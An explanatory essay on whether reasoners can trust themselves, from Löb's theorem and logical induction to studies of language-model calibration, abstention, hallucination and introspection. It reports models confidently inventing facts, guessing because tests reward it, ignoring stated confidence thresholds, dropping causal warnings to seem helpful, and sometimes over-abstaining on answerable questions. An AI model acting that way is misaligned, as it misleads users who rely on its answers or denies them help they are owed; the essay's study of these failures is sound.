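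A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one. Reid's liar likewise says that he is honest. Gödel's theorem still defeated Hilbert's plan, because if a strong system cannot prove its own consistency, the simpler methods within it can't prove that system's consistency either.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result. Let □S mean "the system can prove S". The statement □S → S, or "if the system can prove S, then S is true", expresses trust in the system's proofs of S. Löb's theorem is:

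If the system proves □S → S, then it proves S.

The proof has four steps:

1. Gödel's methods produce a sentence L that the system can prove equivalent to □L → S.
2. Suppose the system proves L. It then proves □L → S. It can also confirm that it has proved L, so it proves □L, and therefore S. The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □S.
3. By assumption, the system proves □S → S. Together with step 2, this gives □L → S.
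4. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L. It therefore proves □L and, by step 3, S.

Suppose a formal system could prove, for every statement S, that if S is provable in the system, then S is true (□S → S). By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every statement, including "0 = 1". By the same theorem, a consistent system can prove □S → S only when it also proves S. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where S is "0 = 1". In that case, □S → S amounts to the claim that the system has no proof of "0 = 1", so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

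Mathematicians can strengthen a formal system by adding an axiom that says the original system is consistent. The stronger system trivially proves the original's consistency but can't prove its own, so anyone who doubts the stronger system needs an even stronger one.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

These theorems concern proof, but a reasoner can be highly confident in itself without one. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed how in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them every day. For instance, it might give a 10% probability to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7 until it has time to calculate the digit.

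The algorithm treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The imaginary market includes a trader for every betting strategy that a reasonably fast program could follow. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose it kept charging 90 cents for bets on a recognisable group of statements, only 70% of which turned out to be true. A trader could profit without limit by betting against them, provided that proofs settled the bets soon enough. The algorithm must therefore eventually correct the same fault that the forecaster found in her record. It does this for every group of statements that a fast program can pick out, so nobody has to choose the right group beforehand.

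Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm comes to trust its own later probabilities. If P_n is its probability on day *n* and *m* is a suitable later day, then roughly:

P_n(S | P_m(S) > p) ≳ p

When a logical inductor assumes that it will later consider a statement more than 90% likely, it already considers that statement at least about 90% likely. It also becomes confident that its axioms lead to no contradiction within any number of steps a program can specify. But if it reasons from the standard axioms of arithmetic, its probability that they will *never* lead to a contradiction settles somewhere between 0 and 1.

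This self-trust holds only approximately and in the long run, with no useful guarantee of how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The self-trust also depends on the later reasoner being the same algorithm, run for longer. Philosophers who discuss trust in one's future beliefs often mention Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens would enchant him and so had good reason not to trust what he would believe when he heard them. A pilot about to climb to 15,000 feet without oxygen has similar reason to distrust their later judgment.

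### The consistent reasoning paradox

A more recent result concerns machines that must answer the same question correctly however it is put. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, claim that any such machine, if it always answers, will give plausible but wrong answers infinitely often, even in basic arithmetic. Their theorem depends on these assumptions:

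- An AI is any function that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, can compute.
- The problems belong to specially constructed collections of optimisation problems with at least two unknowns. An answer is correct if it is within 0.1 of a true solution.
- The machine does not receive the numbers in a problem directly. For each number, it receives a program that can produce a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it for any *n*.
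- Two versions of a problem are equivalent if their programs describe the same numbers. A machine reasons consistently if it always answers and, whenever it is correct on one version, is correct on every equivalent version.
- Questions can be of any length.

In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible time. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 of the dose per second, the best plan is to use only the faster one, for two seconds. If both deliver 1/2, any division of the two seconds between them is equally good.

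Now suppose that the programs for the two rates keep producing 0.5. A tiny difference could still appear after any number of digits, but a machine that always answers must eventually stop checking. Someone who has its code can exploit this. In simplified form, they write programs for the rates that simulate the machine, wait for its answer, and then make the treatment it didn't choose very slightly faster, or either treatment if it chose a mixture. The change is too small to conflict with the digits the machine has already read, but it makes the answer wrong.

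The paradox is that another machine can solve every problem in the collection if it receives only one fixed version of each. In the treatment example, if the collection contains a single problem with equal rates, the machine can store an answer for the version it will receive. For every other problem, it calculates digits until a difference appears.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no checker that always gives a verdict can catch all of a machine's errors, even when given a correct solution. A problem can have several correct solutions, so an answer that differs from the known one may still be right. A checker that uses random numbers also cannot be right with a probability above one half on every input. They conclude that a machine with human-like intelligence cannot be "almost sure", which goes too far in the everyday sense of the phrase because the theorem is about the worst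 case. It does not rule out a checker that is right about 99.9% of the questions people actually ask.

The proposed solution is to let the machine say "I don't know". It works for a set number of minutes and answers only if it has found a solution and a proof. In the treatment example, the machine will find any difference between the rates if the time limit is long enough, and it always says "I don't know" if the rates are equal. The time limit is essential because no machine can always stop, never be wrong, and say "I don't know" in exactly the cases where the rates are equal. In such problems, a trustworthy reasoner can't work out beforehand exactly which questions are beyond it, so it has to try for a while and give up if it finds no proof.

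The result has less to do with ordinary rewording than its name suggests. Bastounis and colleagues introduce it with two versions of a question about whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. Once a machine has understood the question, it can easily compare the numbers, and the difficulty arises only when programs replace them.

The questions that are certain to defeat a machine can be extremely long. In the programming language MATLAB, such a question may be up to 3,300 characters longer than the machine's own code. Bastounis and colleagues reply that only the code for basic arithmetic counts, but nobody knows how to separate that part from the billions of weights in a language model. They also found that ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Claude made mistakes on problems of the treatment type. Chatbots of that time made many mistakes for other reasons, so these failures are weak evidence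 that the theorem matters in practice.

One member of the team, Anders Hansen, had published a related result in 2022 with Matthew Colbrook and Vegard Antun. They showed that for some problems, accurate and stable neural networks exist but no algorithm can produce one. A network is stable if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. According to the University of Cambridge, the result holds however much data and computing power the algorithm has. Proving that a good network exists therefore does not guarantee that training can find it. For some other problems, algorithms can compute such networks.

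### Do the same limits apply to people?

J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later Roger Penrose, argued that people escape Gödel's theorem. They claimed that a person can see that a formal system is consistent even though the system can't prove it, and that the human mind is therefore not a formal system. The usual reply is that people can see this only for systems they have good reason to trust, and nobody has shown that all of a person's own reasoning is consistent. People who give the common answers to the Linda problem or to Kahneman and Tversky's gambles have some evidence that their own reasoning is inconsistent.

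If a computer could in principle carry out everything that human reasoning does, then people have the same computational limits as machines. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and say that people cope with the paradox by admitting when they don't know. If human reasoning is not computable, these theorems may not apply to it, but Alston's problem still does, because it arises for anyone who has to use a faculty to test it.

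The theorems show that no consistent formal reasoner with enough arithmetic can prove that all its proofs are sound, and that no computable reasoner can answer every instance of certain problems without error. But a reasoner needs neither ability to notice that it has judged "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller", or that its 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. If a language model misses errors like these, the cause is more likely to be how its developers built and trained it than the limits of logic.

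## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Researchers can test a language model's knowledge of its own errors by asking it thousands of questions with known answers, much as a weather forecaster can correct her confidence using a record of her forecasts. These tests show that models often have useful information about which of their answers are wrong, but whether a model uses it depends heavily on its training and on the wording of the prompt.

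### Asking a model to mark its own answers

In an influential early study at the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models, the largest with 52 billion weights. They began with multiple-choice questions. A model gives each option's letter a probability of coming next, and these probabilities can serve as its confidence. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, but both accuracy and calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

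Open-ended questions are harder because a model can word the same answer in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are equally right, so the probability of the exact words is not the probability of being correct. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model write an answer, showed it the question and the answer together, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "True", which they called P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Larger models generally did better, and showing the model several of its other attempts first also helped.

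A second measure, P(IK) (for "I know"), is the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, made before it writes one. The models needed extra training to make this estimate. When they were trained only on trivia, P(IK) still helped to identify which mathematics and programming questions they could answer, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the researchers supplied a document that contained the answer.

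Most of these models had only been through pretraining, and later training tends to worsen calibration. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured this effect in four small open models. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was on average 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after fine-tuning on example answers, while their accuracy hardly changed. Adjusting the temperature removed most of the difference, as it had for Kadavath and colleagues' models. Preference training therefore seems to exaggerate a model's confidence more than it destroys the information that confidence is based on.

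### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace them to two causes.

The first is pretraining, which would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't read. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If you catch butterflies at random, the share of your catch that belongs to species you have caught only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species. In the same way, the share of facts that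 appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the model has never seen. For facts without a pattern, and with enough training text, the result is roughly:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's output and the training text contain statements to which the model assigns high probability. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because people don't write that way.

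The bound applies to pretrained models, and developers can change a model's behaviour afterwards. A system that looked up answers in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

The second cause is the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining, so a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but judging by its marking guide, "I don't know" could score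 lower than an answer containing invented facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. If the confidence threshold *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2 points, an error that Moon points out. A 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

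*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, expresses the same rule as a reward. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining, so abstaining is still the better choice.

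### Do models follow a stated rule?

A scoring rule in the prompt helps only if the model acts on it. According to Moon, the four leading models tested in the Nature paper abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time.

Moon ran a more detailed test on open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using 12 versions saved at different stages of training. The 12 versions answered short factual questions under the reward version of the rule. At a threshold of 75%, all of them scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. This alone doesn't show that they chose badly when to answer, because they were right only 35% to 61% of the time when Moon made them answer every question.

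Moon therefore checked whether their decisions changed with the threshold. Half the prompts included an extra instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the 12 versions abstained, on average.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

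The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, a stricter threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. The models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed level of confidence can explain. This happened on about 14% of questions on average, and on up to 40% for one version. Someone who saw only the 91% abstention rate could easily have concluded that the models were following the rule.

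The models may have understood the rule without knowing how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer along with the probability that it was correct. A model told "80%" should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions scored 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 in a smaller test. But when they had to judge their own answers with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only about three percentage points. A model that can compare two numbers it is given may therefore still fail to do so when one of the numbers is its own confidence.

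A simple program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon calibrated each model's P(True), then released an answer only if the calibrated value exceeded the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, this filter released 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, of which 71%, 82% and 89% were right. However, the calibration used the correct answers to the same set of questions. Calibration on general trivia carried over poorly to questions about more obscure subjects, where the filter scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by never answering.

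### Probabilities, words and decisions

A model can indicate its confidence through the probability it assigns to its answer, through a statement such as "I am 90% sure", or by choosing to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether answer probabilities and stated confidence influence the choice to abstain in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

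The researchers first measured confidence without letting the models abstain. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, then separately asked each model to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Next they repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option, and fitted this formula to the results:

P(abstain) = logistic(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

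If b₀ is 4, b₁ is −10 and difficulty has no effect, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is 40%, and abstains only 12% of the time when its confidence is 60%. Difficulty was the share of 20 attempts in which GPT-4o got the question right. Including difficulty helped to check that the models were not just abstaining on questions that are hard in general.

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on abstention as the alternatives they considered. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models after they accounted for the answer probabilities. This is surprising, because stated confidence was a worse guide than the answer probabilities to whether an answer was right. They conclude that both signals partly reflect a richer internal state.

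They then altered that internal state in Gemma. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which its preference was weak. They averaged its internal activity over each group and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often.

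This shows that something related to confidence causes abstention, but it is less clear exactly what. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, so their intervention may have changed that preference directly rather than the model's estimate of being right. Their statistical analysis suggests that the intervention worked mainly by moving probability from the abstention option to the answers, which fits either explanation. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so the model may sometimes have abstained because it judged that none of the options was correct.

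Kumaran and colleagues' results are compatible with Moon's, because a model can abstain mostly on the questions it is least sure about and still ignore the threshold it is given. When Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold in a final experiment, larger models abstained more as it rose. But Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. If one of four options is right, the most likely option has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the rule would have answered every question.

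In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting newer models to abstain on questions they would get wrong. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure subjects.

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
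|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Filter on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The I-CALM prompt asks the model to state its confidence, tells it the points for each outcome and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the filter, which withholds some of a model's answers, to answer as many questions as I-CALM did. The filter was slightly better at choosing which answers to withhold on GPT-5 mini, while I-CALM was better on the other two models. Simply telling a model to admit uncertainty was unreliable. With that instruction alone, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its correct answers, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

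Of the three parts of the prompt, the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect, but the models may not have calculated the best response to it. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence. GPT-5 mini's answers were right about 64.5% of the time and earned an average of 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by abstaining on every question.

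Zong and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while an answer given with 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way. GPT-5 mini scored 0.206 on the questions it answered with the I-CALM prompt, compared with 0.238 for the filter. Its confidence was therefore somewhat more informative than a constant 50%, but not by much.

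Forecasting contests also often use the Brier score, for questions about events that have not happened yet. A model can't have memorised the answers to these questions, and its forecasts can be checked against what happens. During training, though, it may have read the answers to the trivia questions used in these experiments.

A model that holds back when it does not know an answer is not necessarily well calibrated when it does answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 3,000 questions that the models should not have been able to answer. The questions concerned invented people or things, events after the model's training ended, very obscure facts, or a value missing from the accompanying document. On a combined scale of restraint from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.31 and 0.81. All were nearly perfect at finding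 information that a document did contain, so poor reading does not explain the gap. Models that held back more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer, although 14 models are too few to rule out a connection. The measure of restraint also wrongly penalises a model that happens to know an obscure fact and states it correctly.

### Training models to abstain

Ordinary tests reward guessing, so training that rewards the same things should teach models to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes evidence from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that Polina Kirichenko and colleagues assembled to test when models decline to answer. Some of its questions lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. Fine-tuning models for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects that the training had covered. When the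 models had more room to reason, they used it to invent the missing information. The 24% average comes from only two pairs of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Ravikumar argues that training on mathematics problems rewards a model for producing a final number and never for declining, and that this habit then spreads to other tasks. He cites Yin and colleagues, who trained a model on mathematics problems that involved no software tools and found that it became more likely to call tools it did not have. Ravikumar also describes an index by Jackson and colleagues that gives credit for abstaining and deducts a fixed penalty for errors, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

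*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for answering "I don't know" when models are trained on questions with checkable answers. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches with Qwen3-14B. Their selector was a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights, which they trained on 8,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. They compared it with a filter that used the original model's calibrated P(True).

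On trivia questions, the selector released 30.9% of answers instead of 20.2%, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the model itself to abstain brought no consistent gains, but the researchers used only 504 questions for this, so a larger effort might succeed. On a second set of questions, the selector still did better than the filter but worse than never answering.

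Training can also produce a habit that looks like judgement. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3, to decide whether to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%. It answered only 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%, though the instruction had nothing to do with how likely the model was to be right. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same instruction made it answer almost everything too.

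### Does a model inspect itself?

A model might output "I'm not sure" because it has detected something about its own internal state, or because it has learned that people write such things about obscure subjects. Kadavath and colleagues raised a similar concern, that a model that predicts which questions it will get wrong may only have learned which questions are hard.

To separate self-knowledge from knowledge of how difficult questions are, researchers compared two about equally capable models that had learned from different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that it had a little knowledge specific to itself. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain on questions that another model was likely to get wrong, and it chose when to abstain about as well as when it had learned from its own mistakes. Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned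 how difficult questions are in general. Qwen2.5-7B did gain slightly from learning about its own mistakes, though Moon trained it only once. Much of what looks like self-knowledge in these experiments is therefore probably knowledge of how difficult the questions are.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-inspection more directly by changing the internal states of several versions of Anthropic's model Claude and asking what they noticed. In one example, he recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity while it read ordinary text. The difference is a pattern that represents "all caps". He told the model that he might inject a thought into its processing, added the pattern in only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

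In the example with the pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. In the matching trial without the pattern, it reported detecting nothing. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey injected the pattern at the point in the network and the strength that worked best. Some of the other models did so less often.

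Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state, so a different state would have produced a different report.
- The influence is internal, so the model has not simply read its own earlier output and drawn a conclusion.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state before reporting it.

The last condition is the hardest to test. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it is more likely to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may reply "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely. Lindsey therefore first asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, because being more likely to say "love" doesn't by itself lead a model to answer "yes". He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence.

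In another experiment, which did not ask the model to introspect, Lindsey put the word "bread" into its reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that word, it accepted the word as intended. The model was therefore checking its earlier internal state, not just whether the word suited the conversation. Kadavath and colleagues had noted in 2022 that their models had no way to distinguish words they had written from words someone else had supplied.

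These results are good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but they don't show that models generally have access to their own reasoning. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialised, and that models never face injected patterns in ordinary use. Models that correctly detected a pattern often added details about the experience that he could not verify and that may be invented. A model that can detect an injected pattern may also fail to detect an ordinary mistake, because the mistake comes from its normal processing and need not look unusual.

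Lindsey mentions studies that identified circuits, or groups of connected components, that help models distinguish familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. But a model can recognise a name without being able to recall a particular fact about that person. If it treats recognising the name as a sign that it knows the fact, it will be overconfident about familiar people whose details it doesn't know. That is one possible reason why ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a specific but wrong title when Kalai and colleagues asked about Adam Kalai's dissertation.

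### Missing facts and faulty reasoning

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts that a model lacks, and such gaps often show up in its answers. When DeepSeek-V3 lacked information about a birthday, it gave a different date each time it was asked. A program that repeats a question can treat such disagreement as a warning. But Terven and colleagues note that checks based on agreement can miss consistent errors. Such a check would have missed the errors of Jev, the commercial model that failed the adapted Linda problem in all 500 responses.

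Asking the model for the probability that its own answer is correct, P(True), may not help either. The same network produces both the answer and P(True), so a model that confuses an altered puzzle with the familiar version may make the same mistake when it checks. A separately trained selector can catch the error only if its training data included similar errors labelled as wrong.

Some reasoning errors also call for a better method rather than an answer of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again telling it to respond only if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. The word was in the question, so the model had all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably gets such questions right by spelling out the word and checking each letter.

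Sometimes a model has the right method but does not use it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on six business scenarios. Each scenario included a statistical link that was not enough to show cause and effect. For example, if departments using an AI tool have higher sales, the tool may have raised sales, or the successful departments may have had more money to spend on tools.

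The four models warned against a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of trials when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice about the same link. Only one of the 200 responses to requests for a specific recommendation or a supporting rationale kept the warning. Okumura attributes this to training that rewards helpfulness, though the experiment did not compare models trained in different ways. The omission affected the substance of the advice, which depended on the causal claim, although a request for advice also invites a shorter, more decisive reply.

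Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships". The warnings returned in 71.4% to 100% of cases, so the models had already been able to give them. This takes far fewer resources than retraining a model, but the prompt directed the models to causation, so its writer had already identified the likely fault.

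## What can training data not reveal about a model's limits?

Tests with known answers show how often a model is wrong about cases like those in the test. A model can pass them and still be unsuitable for the decision someone wants to make with it. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

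*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one model learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the records, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The project's doctors thought the reason was probably that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk.

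Suppose that 5% of asthma patients died after intensive care, but 25% would have died at home. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the records. If a hospital takes 5% to mean "low risk" and sends these patients home, a quarter of them will die. The model has estimated one probability and the hospital needs another:

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 25%

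Records of a million more patients who received the usual care would make the 5% figure more precise but would not help estimate the 25%. Even if doctors had let some asthma patients stay at home, they would probably have chosen the mildest cases. Courts face a related problem, known as selective labels, because they can observe only how released defendants behave.

In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under usual care. Caruana (2017) also notes that collecting the missing data would be unethical, because researchers would have to withhold intensive care from people who need it.

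### What more data can reduce

Statisticians call uncertainty "epistemic" if more data would reduce it and "aleatoric", from the Latin word for dice, if it would remain. Suppose someone is about to toss a bent coin that lands heads with an unknown probability θ. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is:

Var(toss) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

E[θ(1 − θ)] is the aleatoric part, the unpredictability of the toss itself. Var(θ) is the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing how bent the coin is. If every value of θ is equally likely, the two parts are 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 1/4. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, the epistemic part is close to zero, but the total is still about 1/4. A sensible person would put the chance of heads at 50% before and after those tosses, despite knowing far more about the coin afterwards.

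Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the records contain. If patients of the same age and temperature sometimes live and sometimes die, more records of age and temperature won't show who will die, but a blood test might.

The asthma estimate fits neither category, because it was a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A learner can also calculate low uncertainty even when every hypothesis it can express is false.

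### Growing confident in the least bad hypothesis

Suppose a learner that follows Bayes' rule considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and starts by giving them equal probability. The coin is actually fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 60% are:

(0.6 / 0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794

The learner is now 99.9% confident of something false. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1.

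In general, if the observations are independent, the learner's confidence ends up on the hypothesis *q* that is closest to the true probabilities *p*, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

The divergence is 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% one, so the 60% hypothesis ends up with nearly all of the probability. The least bad hypothesis gets this much however bad it is, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other and their probabilities must add up to one.

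A check from outside the list of hypotheses can expose this error. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, 1,000 tosses would produce about 570 to 630 heads in 95% of cases. A result of 500 shows the hypothesis is false, but someone must still think of a better one.

The check doesn't detect a false hypothesis that fits the data well. For example, the Boltzmann model of human raters can fit well when most raters share a bias, and more ratings of the same kind then make a developer more confident in the wrong rewards. The asthma rule would also pass the check, because it described the recorded deaths correctly.

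### No learning without assumptions

Even when the training data contain answers to the right question, they don't determine what to predict for cases outside them. Wolpert (1996) made this old problem precise in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, with a result now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. It shows that every learning algorithm does equally well on cases outside the training data when all errors count as equally bad and performance is averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases.

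Suppose a model classifies patients by whether they are over 65, have asthma and have a fever, which makes eight kinds of patient. The training records label five of these kinds as high risk or not. The other three could be labelled in eight possible ways. Whatever the model predicts, it gets all three right under one of these labellings, two right under three, one right under three and none right under one. Averaged over the eight labellings, it gets 1.5 out of 3 right, the same as tossing a coin. Abstaining on some cases doesn't help, because on average the model is still correct on half of the cases it answers.

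The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between algorithms. In cross-validation, a developer tests each algorithm on data held back from training and picks the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert showed that this does no better on average than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the most errors. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that scientists who prefer cross-validation are therefore assuming something about which patterns the world is likely to contain.

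The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that its average over all possible labellings is unrealistic. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) points out that if all labellings are equally likely, the training labels provide no information about unseen cases. Nearly all labellings are patternless, and fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. Real problems, the paper argues, share much structure, and neural networks are well suited to it. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already designed a learner that prefers simple explanations and, under reasonable assumptions, performs well on every problem with this kind of structure.

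*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts that any learner working from data alone must have a built-in bias, but denies that this makes all algorithms equally good. Many standard algorithms take a model of the problem as well as data, so users can choose assumptions that suit the case.

This reply is convincing for ordinary prediction. Neural networks predict unseen cases much better than a coin toss, so the theorem's average can't describe the problems people give them. But the pneumonia records had plenty of structure too. The asthma rule is simple, so a preference for simple rules would have made a learner adopt it sooner.

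### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A model might at least detect that a case is unlike anything in its training data. Caruana and colleagues found a gap in one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, when they trained a new model on it. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of the patients, apparently because staff entered zero for any rate that was normal or not measured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered the true figures, a patient with an ordinary heart rate of 80 would be unlike anyone in the training data.

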